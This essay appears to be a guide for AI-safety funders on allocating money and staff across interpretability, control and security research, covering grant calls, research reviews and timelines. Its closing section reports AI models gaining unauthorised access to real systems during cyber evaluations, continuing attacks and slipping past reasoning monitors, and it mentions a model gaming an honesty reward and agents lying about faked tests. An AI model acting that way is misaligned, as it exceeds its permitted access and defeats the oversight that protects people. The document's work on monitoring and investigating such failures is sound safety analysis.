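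Published results can also help other funders. If nine others face the same choice between A and B, they can read the results of a perfect pilot without paying for it, and each one's expected value rises from 10 to 15. The funder who pays gets only 13.5, so all ten may wait for someone else to pay unless they agree to share the cost.

### Does diversification excuse weak work?

Almost any project can claim to be different. If unusual assumptions are enough to justify a grant, as Krakovna's comment on MIRI might suggest, a funder could support research whose assumptions are rare because they are wrong. Looking for low correlation can make this worse, because even a useless safeguard can score well. An alarm that goes off at random half the time is independent of every other safeguard. Adding it to the monitor that misses 20% of harmful actions would reduce the misses to 10%, compared with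 the 12% from adding another monitor, but it would also flag half of all harmless actions.

The funder can avoid this mistake by comparing methods at the same rate of false alarms. A random alarm that flags 5% of harmless actions also catches 5% of harmful ones, so it reduces the misses from 20% to 19%. A method is worth adding only if it does better than chance on the cases existing safeguards miss. Applicants who say their method is independent can name some of these cases and show how it does on them.

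Early theoretical work can't pass such a test, because there is nothing to run yet. Krakovna suggested that grantmakers filter proposals for quality and then perhaps choose among those that pass by lottery. Funders who want variety could replace the lottery with a preference for proposals based on neglected assumptions. They would still reject weak proposals, however unusual the assumptions.

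## Turning a chosen split into grants and hires

A funder that has chosen a split still needs proposals worth funding and staff who can judge them. The way it looks for proposals can accidentally change the split. For example, university interpretability labs are used to answering public calls, but a funder is probably more likely to find someone who wants to start an auditing organisation by searching for founders.

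### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

A request for proposals (RFP) is a public call that names the research a funder wants to pay for. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, used its *Request for Proposals* (2025) to offer roughly $40 million over five months for technical safety research in 21 areas. It starred the eight areas it was especially eager to fund, put a dagger on three where it would hold proposals to a high bar, and left ten unmarked.

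Eight of the 21 areas count as interpretability under a broad definition. The conditions in the table come from the longer guide for applicants, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025).

| Area | Mark | Main condition or preference |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Star | Compare them with the strongest black-box baselines |
| White-box estimation of rare misbehaviour | Star | Preferably use cases where brute-force sampling can check the estimate |
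| Activation monitoring | None | Compare probes with strong baselines, such as a fine-tuned or prompted classifier |
| Finding feature representations | None | Name the weakness of SAEs and similar methods that the project tackles |
| Toy models | None | Explain what the small network would teach |
| Interpretability benchmarks | None | Preferably use networks with realistic internal structure |
| Externalising reasoning (moving more of it into text) | None | Go further than companies already have reason to |
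| More transparent architectures | Dagger | Eventually build a working language model, and test whether it is easier to interpret |

Open Philanthropy starred white-box applications, the work that most resembles pragmatic interpretability. It wanted researchers to use model internals for tasks such as steering, removing dangerous knowledge or getting a model to show its full abilities. It required comparisons with baselines because interpretability had rarely beaten black-box methods. It cited an attempt to reduce a model's bias by steering with SAE features, which worked no better than prompting.

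A method that performs worse than the baseline could still be worth funding. Open Philanthropy applied the test for a useful second safeguard in a funding condition, pointing out that a probe might be less accurate than another monitor but improve the results when a company used both. It also starred the estimation of rare misbehaviour, although a black-box method had performed best in an early comparison there. Sampling may never find a sufficiently rare behaviour, but a method based on the model's activations might still estimate its probability.

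Finding features and studying toy models are closer to ambitious interpretability, and Open Philanthropy starred neither. It was still willing to fund work to reverse-engineer small networks. For work on features, it preferred substantially new methods to small improvements in SAE scores, because it didn't want too many researchers working on one small part of the problem.

Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for the dagger on transparent architectures, a category that would probably have included Gao's plan to build an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1. The topic had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and the funder might lack the expertise to recognise a useful proposal. The second reason isn't evidence against the research, though, and a funder could deal with it by hiring an adviser. Open Philanthropy also warned that its whole list leaned towards areas its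 evaluators knew, so another funder that treated the stars as a ranking would inherit that bias.

### What the calls paid for

Open Philanthropy's previous big technical call, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (2021), had far fewer headings, with only four: measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful AI. It offered applicants up to $1 million over two years. Bergal and Beckstead (2021), who ran the call, had Chris Olah, one of the field's pioneers, write the interpretability section. He asked for work towards turning trained networks into algorithms that people can understand. In 2025 Open Philanthropy still funded such work, but it gave its star to people who could show that the understanding was useful.

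The 2021 call paid out $16.6 million, according to *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* from Good Ventures, Coefficient's main funding partner. Open Philanthropy's page of the same name, from when the total was $14.5 million, lists 24 recipients. Six of them worked on interpretability, but without the size of each grant we can't tell what share of the money they got. One of the six, David Bau of Northeastern University, later received another $562,128 over two years for research on interpreting language models. An open call can therefore be useful beyond its first round of grants, because it helps a funder find people to support again.

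Coefficient Giving's technical grantmaking more than tripled in 2025, which is the closest thing to a result for that year's call. The funder says the call contributed to the increase, but the total covers all its technical grants. Until somebody sorts those grants by area, the call's stars are evidence only of what the funder wanted to support.

### The search for founders

The technical call closed on April 15, 2025, as planned in Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). A shortage of staff played a larger part in closing a separate call, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance. Coefficient had hoped to keep that call open indefinitely, but closed it in January 2026 so that more staff could look for gaps in the field and try to fill them.

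In September 2026, Coefficient Giving extended this approach by launching *Project Tailwind* to find people to start ambitious AI safety organisations. Besides a public call, it uses talent scouts, direct outreach and pitch days, and it pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder.

The argument for funders recruiting founders is that nobody can apply on behalf of an organisation that doesn't exist. Coefficient's chief executive writes that many of its best grants were far above its usual standard, but became possible only after its staff recruited a founder or more or less created the organisation themselves. He also warns against treating grantees almost as subcontractors who carry out the funder's plan. A funder that chooses both the problem and the founder may never hear that it chose the wrong problem.

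Coefficient Giving has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. For instance, it approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after first speaking with him. He will set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Coefficient says staff time is now the main limit on its impact, and it has made similar claims before. In *New roles on my team*, an earlier hiring post, the head of its technical team estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants the previous year, and wrote that more capacity could readily double its giving. Technical giving grew about sixfold by 2025, which fits the claim, although faster approvals and a wider choice of good projects probably contributed too.

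People trying to hire grantmakers have an incentive to emphasise how much grantmakers matter, so their claims call for some caution. A funder short of staff could also give more to organisations it already knows, since this takes less investigation. Coefficient does some of this, for example by renewing its support for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years. But a good organisation may have no excellent use for another $10 million, or may not want to depend on one funder. In those cases, another grantmaker wouldn't help much unless they could find somebody new to fund.

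Project Tailwind says on its page that talent is the bottleneck. Talent and staff time could both be bottlenecks, since finding scarce founders takes a lot of staff time. But a funder that can't find enough founders should pay for training and outreach, while one with a queue of good proposals should hire evaluators. Counting the proposals that meet its standard and have waited more than two months would help a funder tell which problem it has.

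Scarce staff time also favours large grants. Coefficient's technical grants in 2025 averaged less than $800,000, so the Tsimerman grant was worth about 13 of them. Interpretability researchers at universities often need only small grants, so they could lose out even if the funder never decides to spend less on interpretability.

### Ways to give money away

Open calls are good at finding people a funder has never met. The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for its first round. The institute reports that it asked 101 applicants for full proposals and announced 60 grantees. The project has £27 million from the government and partners including OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million.

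The short first stage saves a lot of work. If a short application takes half an hour to read and a full one takes ten hours to assess, reading 800 short applications and assessing about 100 full ones takes about 1,400 hours. Assessing 800 full proposals would take 8,000 hours, more than four years of one person's work. Open Philanthropy used the same approach in 2025, asking for 300 words first and aiming to reply within two weeks.

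An open call may still reject the unusual ideas it was meant to attract, because they are the hardest to assess. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that a general grants programme run by the blog Astral Codex Ten received 654 applications and made 42 grants. The organisers turned down some good ideas because they couldn't examine them closely enough to feel comfortable funding them.

A narrower call for proposals makes applications easier to compare. The AI Safety Fund issued separate calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients who shared more than $5 million. One of them, Apollo Research, is building black-box monitors to catch scheming. None of the four calls was reserved for interpretability, so an interpretability researcher would have had to fit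 their idea to one of those topics.

Schmidt Sciences links its giving to published research questions and has a $10 million AI safety science programme, listed in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Open Philanthropy, in its guide, also directed people working on rare misbehaviour to Schmidt's SAFE-AI call. The open problems in mechanistic interpretability that Sharkey and colleagues set out for Schmidt could form the basis of a call reserved for the field. Reserving money protects interpretability proposals from reviewers who don't understand the field, but it also spares weak ones from competing with strong proposals from other areas.

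The table compares five ways of giving money away. The entries are rough judgements, since nobody has tested these methods on the same set of projects.

| Mechanism | Funder's staff time | Speed | Openness to unexpected ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | High for each round, moderate for each grant | Months | High, if reviewers understand the idea |
| Sought-out grant | High for each grant | Days to months | Low, unless the funder consults widely |
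| Regranting | Low after choosing the regranters | Days to weeks | As wide as the regranters' contacts |
| Prize | High when setting the rules, then low | Depends on the problem | High about methods, low about goals |
| New institution | Very high at first | A year or more | Depends on the founder |

Calls for proposals and grants that funders seek out both require research before funders award money. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* describes a training stream for future grantmakers. Trainees write sections of calls for proposals, which usually requires a long literature review and the opinions of many outsiders. For grants that funders seek out, trainees assess neglected problems, interview experts and pitch the work to people who might do it.

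Regranting means that a funder gives someone outside its organisation a budget to hand out. It suits small, urgent requests, such as a student's computing bill, because the regranter often already knows the applicant. These relationships also create conflicts of interest, so the funder needs rules about grants to friends and colleagues.

Prizes work best when anyone can check the result. For example, AuditBench's agent achieved a 35.5% success rate with ordinary chat, and a funder could reward the first team to double that rate on models the organisers keep secret. The funder wouldn't have to guess whether an SAE, a better prompt or something new would win. However, teams have to pay for the work before they know whether they'll win, so prizes exclude many people without other funding. Prizes are also a poor fit for ambitious interpretability while nobody agrees on what counts as understanding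 a network.

Incubators can do some of the work of starting institutions. Catalyze Impact says eleven organisations took part in a London programme it ran in the winter of 2024–25, and a number of them had already raised some money. Finding out how many were worth starting would take a few years.

### Matching people to approaches

Training programmes make a similar decision when they choose mentors. If MATS had replaced two of its eight interpretability streams in summer 2026 with control streams, interpretability's share would have fallen from 24% to 18%, even if the same people had applied. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, so the choice could affect the field for years. Programme directors should decide how many mentors they want in each subject before they look at individual applications, because otherwise the approach with the most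 established researchers will tend to keep the most places.

When people choose their own work, comparative advantage matters more than who is best at each job. Suppose Ana would produce nine units of value a year in interpretability or eight in control, and Ben would produce three in interpretability or six in control. A team that needs one person in each should put Ana in interpretability and Ben in control, for a total of 15 units. The reverse gives 11, even though Ana is better than Ben at control.

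Switching fields also reduces a researcher's output during retraining. Suppose an interpretability researcher produces ten units a year and would produce 13 in control after six months of retraining at half output. Retraining loses 2.5 units, which the researcher makes up in another ten months at three extra units a year, so the switch breaks even after 16 months. If retraining took a full year, it would break even after 32 months. Someone who expects dangerous systems in two years should switch if retraining takes six months, but not if it takes a year.

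How long retraining takes depends on which skills carry over. Several areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call use the same skills as interpretability. In latent adversarial training, for example, researchers search a model's activations for states that trigger bad behaviour, then train the model to behave well in those states. Interpretability researchers already know how to read and change activations. Monte MacDiarmid, who received funding for interpretability through the 2021 call, later worked on detecting backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour), and Open Philanthropy's 2025 guide cites the results.

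Interpretability researchers would have to learn other skills from scratch. A control evaluation needs realistic tasks that give a model a chance to cause harm, a team that designs the safeguards, and another team that attacks them. Research on how models exploit human judges needs experiments with people. An interpretability researcher could move into control more gradually by joining a control team to build its probes and learning from colleagues how to design attacks.

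Bringing in people who don't work on AI safety yet can expand one approach without taking researchers from another. Open Philanthropy recommended its starred research area on rare misbehaviour to people with strong theoretical backgrounds. A mathematician might start contributing there much sooner than in a job that mostly involves engineering.

Some researchers may do more good as grantmakers than by doing research. Jake Mendel, a former interpretability researcher, mentors the MATS stream for grantmakers. A grantmaker who makes $20 million of annual grants 5% more valuable adds the equivalent of $1 million in average grants, or about five researchers at $200,000 each. But the gain disappears if the funder would have made the same grants anyway, and an exceptional researcher may be harder to replace than a grantmaker.

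### When good proposals run short

Suppose a funder sets aside $20 million for an area but receives only $8 million of proposals that meet its standard. It should first find out whether the area has too few good projects or the call for proposals failed to attract them. It can ask successful applicants what they would do with more money and invite applicants who narrowly missed the standard to reapply. In 2025 Open Philanthropy kept its application form open three extra months for applicants it had asked to revise and resubmit.

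If this doesn't help, the funder has $12 million left. Let one unit be the benefit of spending $1 million on the best alternative area today, and suppose good work in the original area yields two units per $1 million. A year's delay reduces the value of any research by 20%. The table lists the other assumptions, and all of them are invented.

| Use of the $12 million | Assumption | Expected units |
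|---|---|---|
| Fund the weaker proposals | They yield half a unit per million | 6.0 |
| Spend it on the other area now | It yields one unit per million | 12.0 |
| Wait a year | 40% chance of enough good proposals; otherwise the money goes to the other area | 13.4 |
| Train people | $2 million adds 15 researchers after two years; $10 million goes to the other area now | 13.5 |
| Found a group with all the money | After a year's delay, 50% chance of three units per million; otherwise nothing | 14.4 |
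| Found a group in stages | Same chance, but $9 million of the $12 million depends on a good first year | 18.0 |

Lowering the bar is the worst choice here because the money would do twice as much good elsewhere. It makes sense only if the funder can't move the money, for instance because a donor restricted it to this area. The shortage also suggests that the funder may have overestimated the area's marginal return when it set the $20 million target.

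Waiting looks slightly better than spending the money elsewhere, but the 40% is probably too optimistic. If the funder plans to spend another $20 million on the area next year, it will have $32 million available, and it would need four times as many good proposals as this year to use it all. Waiting makes more sense when the shortage of good proposals has a temporary cause, such as a deadline in the middle of the university term.

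Training researchers makes later budgets more productive. Fifteen researchers at $200,000 each could use $3 million a year, and each million yields one unit more than it would elsewhere. The table includes only two years of this benefit. The funder can pay these researchers from future budgets, so it doesn't need to save the other $10 million for them. It would break even if the training added about nine researchers.

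Open Philanthropy gave about $1.04 million to ARENA, the coding programme mentioned earlier, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. New researchers also need supervisors, so it may help to fund research and training together. Open Philanthropy did this with the grant described in its *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group*, which provided $737,000 over two years for interpretability research, course materials and mentoring.

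Founding a group in stages does best because the funder can move most of the money elsewhere if the group fails. The advantage shrinks if the founder is very likely to succeed. At an 80% chance of success, staging adds 1.4 units instead of 3.6, and the group might lose more than that if it can't promise senior researchers a job beyond the first year. In its governance call, Coefficient usually preferred to start new grantees on $200,000 to $2 million a year and renew the grant after seeing results, but it committed $160 million to Resolution from the start.

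None of these figures includes staff time. Founding a group in stages yields six units more than spending the $12 million on the other area, but it could occupy a grantmaker for months. If the grantmaker could instead approve 20 ordinary grants in that time, each worth 0.4 units more than the alternative use of its money, the funder should make those grants and spend the $12 million on the other area, because it would gain eight units instead of six.

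## Reviewing results and moving resources

A funder that releases money in stages has to decide at each stage whether the work justifies more funding. Few organisations explain such decisions in public, but Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind did when it cut back its research on SAEs.

### Why Google DeepMind's team cut back on SAEs

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), hoping they would turn any activation into a short list of readable features and make most other interpretability work far easier.

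Researchers mostly scored an SAE on how accurately it rebuilt a model's activations and how few features it used. Using more features usually makes the rebuilt activations more accurate, so a design is better if it improves one score without worsening the other. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reported this kind of improvement for their gated SAE in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

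Nobody knew how much such an improvement mattered. A perfect reconstruction would have been a major success, but the team didn't know how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful, or what it would be useful for. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

Smith and colleagues made faster progress once they asked what they could do with an SAE. The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems, they should already make something new possible. SAEs failed this test in the team's experiment on harmful requests. They also gave no advantage in the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, though the team says it would have expected them to make steering easier.

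Smith and colleagues write that their own result was not enough to justify a change of direction. They made the change because other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for classification, steering and removing knowledge. They argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs win. They were right to wait for results on several tasks, because their own experiment tested whether a classifier that relies on a few concepts generalises better, and that could be false even if SAEs found exactly the right concepts.

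The team still recommends SAEs for finding things that nobody thought to look for, and it said it might return to SAE research if somebody made significant progress on their main flaws. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and wants some of the field to continue it, but says it is hard to tell whether too many people work on it.

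According to Wiblin, Nanda used to see interpretability as a "low chance of incredibly big deal" and now sees it as a "high chance of medium big deal". A large enough benefit can make up for a low chance, so this change doesn't necessarily make interpretability a better bet.

### What the team has done since

The team kept building SAEs. Less than three weeks after publishing its new approach, it released *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025), a free set of interpretability tools, including SAEs, for every model in the Gemma 3 family.

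The interpretability team put most of its effort elsewhere. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team helped build the probes that now guard Gemini against misuse. It also investigates suspicious behaviour to find out whether a model meant harm, and has built agents that report how the behaviour of two versions of a model differs. Other safety researchers at the company have used these agents to check what their training methods changed. Some of the team's work now has little to do with interpretability. For example, it trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents meant to give the model chosen traits, as described in an informal update, *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits*.

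Colleagues have adopted the new work, which is reasonable evidence that it is useful. But this is the company's own account, and nobody knows what the same people would have achieved with another two years of SAE research. The team was probably right to leave SAEs, but there were still better tools for reading activations to be found. Anthropic's two most promising interpretability results of 2026, the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders, are both new ways of reading activations.

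### A procedure for reviewing research

A funder can adapt the team's method as follows:

1. Name the real goal, such as detecting deception in future AI systems.
2. Choose a proxy task on today's models. Ask whether success at it would really make you think the goal was closer, and choose another task if it wouldn't.
3. Try the simplest methods first, and develop new ones only if they fail.
4. Fix a review date.
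5. Write down which results would end, continue or enlarge the work.

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom Nanda's team supervised through MATS, followed much of this procedure. They wanted to control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove. For their proxy task, they put the cue in every training example and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. Several methods failed before they succeeded by deleting the unwanted concept from the model's activations during training. They could tell that the earlier methods had failed because they had fixed the task at the start.

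Step 3 can save a lot of money. In *White-box Methods for AI Control*, a fireside chat with Joshua Clymer, Nanda said that prompting had solved the last two problems his team tried.

Nanda's team doesn't ask for written thresholds, but funders need them, because a grantee who has seen the results can nearly always find a reason to continue. Take a six-month grant for a probe that detects when a coding agent lies about having faked its tests. The simple baseline is a language model that reads the agent's transcript. The grantee collects 100 real lies that the baseline missed, and sets the probe to raise a false alarm on 5% of honest answers. The funder might agree to these rules in advance:

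| Missed lies that the probe catches | Decision |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | End the grant |
| 10 to 24 | Extend it once, for three months |
| 25 or more, with a similar result on a second model | Double the budget |

A useless probe would catch about five of the 100 lies by luck, with about a 3% chance of catching ten or more. With 20 lies, its chance of catching at least 10% would rise to about one in four. Before making the grant, the funder should therefore check that the grantee can collect enough examples to distinguish a working probe from a useless one.

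### How long to wait

Nanda's team tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working, and drops it if there are no promising signs. Researchers review their findings every few days and, at the end of the two weeks, ideally talk to someone outside the project. If they still have no proxy task but want to continue, the team recommends one extension of fixed length.

Short checks work well when ideas are plentiful and experiments are quick. Suppose one idea in five is good, and a good idea takes four weeks on average to produce its first clear result, with the same chance each week until it does. A good idea then has a 39% chance of producing a clear result within two weeks and an 86% chance within eight. In 48 weeks, a researcher could give 24 ideas two weeks each and expect about 1.9 clear results, or give six ideas eight weeks each and expect about 1.0. With two-week checks,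 the researcher abandons most of the good ideas but still expects more results, because they try four times as many ideas.

That changes if every experiment takes three weeks before it can show anything. The two-week rule then yields no promising results, while the eight-week rule still yields about 0.9 a year. Nanda's team accepts that some research, such as developing new model architectures, needs longer periods. The review should come after the first experiment that could reasonably succeed, and the researcher should give that date before starting. For an ambitious programme such as Gao's, this might mean one review a year.

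### How reviews go wrong

Researchers can get better at the proxy task without getting any closer to the goal. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such thoughts but miss a model that deceives people strategically. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the same problem in AI training, where a model learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by piling on disclaimers. The company undid three days of training, partly for this reason. A reviewer can check for this problem in research by testing the method on a kind of example the researchers have never used.

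Anthropic's automated researchers show how far this can go, because they can try a proxy task many times at little cost. Anthropic warns that the evaluations in that experiment are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that it didn't check whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

Reviewers can also end slow research too early. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which carried out the Sonnet 4.5 steering, prefers to explore freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. One of its projects began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The team worked for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent this character. It could then test whether strengthening that direction made the model harder to jailbreak. Nanda's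 team agrees that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with a proxy task. It attributes the success of Lindsey's team partly to unusually good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where there is a lot left to discover. Most grantees don't have that access, so funders should be slower to give them the same freedom.

Sunk costs, by contrast, encourage a group to continue. A group that has spent a year building SAEs will want that year to have been worthwhile, but the time is gone whether or not the group continues. The SAEs still matter to the decision because they reduce the work needed for the next experiment. A reviewer can account for the tools without counting the time already spent by asking whether they would fund the next stage if a new group with the same tools proposed it.

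It is harder to notice when researchers are following fashion. Shah and Farquhar believe their team's change of direction significantly influenced interpretability research elsewhere. Some of the people who followed probably had good reasons, but the results against SAEs mostly concern known concepts, so they are a poor reason to cancel a project that looks for unexpected ones. Nanda's team recommends studying new and neglected phenomena, but this can also cause crowding because, as the team points out, many researchers will have the same idea for a follow-up once a discovery has gone viral.

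### Can a proxy task measure understanding?

In 2026 a critic of pragmatic interpretability argued that it combines the disadvantages of two approaches, because researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals but then have to beat black-box methods that don't require this work. The critic said that projects continue because they improved a metric, whether or not anyone learned how the model works, and that eventually nobody asks whether they did. The critic thought researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving the metric.

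The critic's example was the natural language autoencoder. Its descriptions can contain false details, and nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description. The tool could therefore fail as an explanation and mislead people who use it as a monitor.

The complaint about cost is weak, at least for a funder, who should choose the cheaper method if it solves the same safety problem equally well. The worry about understanding is more serious, because a funder that looks only at benchmark scores could stop paying for explanations without ever deciding to.

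Nanda's team replies that a proxy task, such as an auditing game, can itself test understanding. A researcher can also make a prediction that would probably fail if the explanation were wrong. For instance, if a single direction controls refusal, deleting it should make the model answer harmful requests, and it does.

Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin tested a more surprising explanation, that a model trained to reason mainly learns when to use skills it already has, such as going back to correct a mistake. They let the original model, from before reasoning training, write the answers and used the reasoning-trained model only to signal when to go back. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance. The project's result was an explanation, and the hybrid was a test of it, so the project didn't need to beat another method.

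A funder can apply this by asking applicants whether their main result will be a method or an explanation. A new method has to beat the simple alternatives, and an explanation has to predict something people wouldn't otherwise expect, preferably without interpretability jargon. The critic is still right that explanations get no credit under this procedure if they predict nothing testable on today's models, even though some of them may be correct and important.

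### Timelines and long-term research

Beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive should affect how much money a funder keeps for slow research. Nanda's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five, partly because current models are better stand-ins for systems that arrive soon. In *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah said his group usually plans between three months and five years ahead.

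A simple model shows how much these beliefs matter. Short-term work helps whenever dangerous AI arrives, while an eight-year programme helps only if it finishes first, which has probability P. Each doubling of spending on short-term work adds one unit of value, and each doubling on the long programme adds b units if it finishes in time. The best share for the long programme is then

share = bP / (1 + bP)

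With b = 2, the share is 50% if P is 50%, about 29% if P is 20%, and about 9% if P is 5%. People who disagree only about timelines can therefore reasonably differ by a factor of five on the share for long-term research. The formula always gives the programme some share, which would be wrong if a small programme couldn't achieve anything. P should also include the chance that AI labour speeds up the programme enough to finish in time.

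Small changes in belief matter much less. If P falls from 20% to 15%, the share falls only from 29% to 23%. A funder shouldn't close a research group just because an impressive new model comes out, since rebuilding the group could take years.

Shorter timelines have changed what Google DeepMind's safety researchers do. They used to avoid working on Gemini's immediate problems, because fixing them took a lot of effort and seemed to teach little about future risks. Shah and Farquhar write that the researchers now work closely with the Gemini teams, partly because Gemini models might soon drive AI research.

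Nanda's team would want regular feedback even if powerful AI were 20 years away, because it thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps. The team also notes that if funders support basic science because future systems may work very differently, they will find it hard to tell which findings would carry over to those systems.

Sometimes it is best to wait for a better proxy. In December 2025 the team considered it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words, but didn't think it could study the problem productively because it was too unclear what such models would look like. By July 2026 Google DeepMind had studied the transparency of DiffusionGemma, a model that does some of its work in vectors before producing text. A review can therefore end with a condition for restarting the work, such as the release of a suitable model.

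### Moving people under pressure

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but somebody had left it open by mistake. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the transfer of 150 product engineers to security as part of the company's response. Anthropic says the transfer was part of an effort that began in early April, before the company knew about the incidents.

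The company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers from training new models to safeguards and security. It also paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

If the 150 engineers stayed for about three months, they did roughly 37 person-years of work. They outnumbered the 122 people whom McAleese counted in interpretability organisations in 2025. A company can evidently move people much faster than a foundation. But few of these engineers could have done interpretability research, so their transfer doesn't show that Anthropic valued security more than interpretability.

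Anthropic got better protection for its models and systems in return. For example, it reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. The main downside was probably delayed products and some delay in training new models, which many safety researchers would welcome. The company says that security took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. If that included alignment research, the shift also set back safety work, and Anthropic doesn't say by how much.

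The effort missed the evaluation environments where the incidents happened, especially those run by outside companies. In a letter, US Rep. Casar's office complains that an April incident went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic later found another incident, from January.

After the disclosures, Anthropic moved resources again, pausing some evaluations and the riskier training environments while it built monitors that can stop a model in real time. In later tests, these monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact missed the worst case, because Claude Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat its situation as a simulation.

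Interpretability played a small part in the investigation. The most informative method was to rerun Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with the evidence changed. It kept attacking when the researchers made the environment look more real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Readings of its activations weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. This was useful supporting evidence but would not by itself justify a larger interpretability budget.

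Anthropic believes that properly isolated environments would have prevented all the incidents. Checking a network setting takes far less work than running a research programme, so it was right to do that first. But isolating the environments wouldn't explain why the models were willing to attack, and the company found no single cause in Mythos 5's training. A company that moved its alignment researchers to security after such an incident would delay the search for a cause.

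Foundations have less reason to follow a company's emergency shift, because the company already has a strong commercial incentive to secure its own systems. Outside funders might do more good by paying for independent investigators. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to spend an initial eight weeks investigating Anthropic's incidents, with access to transcripts and staff.

Return criteria like Anthropic's are a good way to keep a temporary move from becoming permanent, but teams can meet them while problems remain. Most teams had met theirs by early summer, when the evaluation environments were still a weak point. Before sending people back, a company could ask outsiders to spend a week looking for weaknesses that the criteria don't cover.
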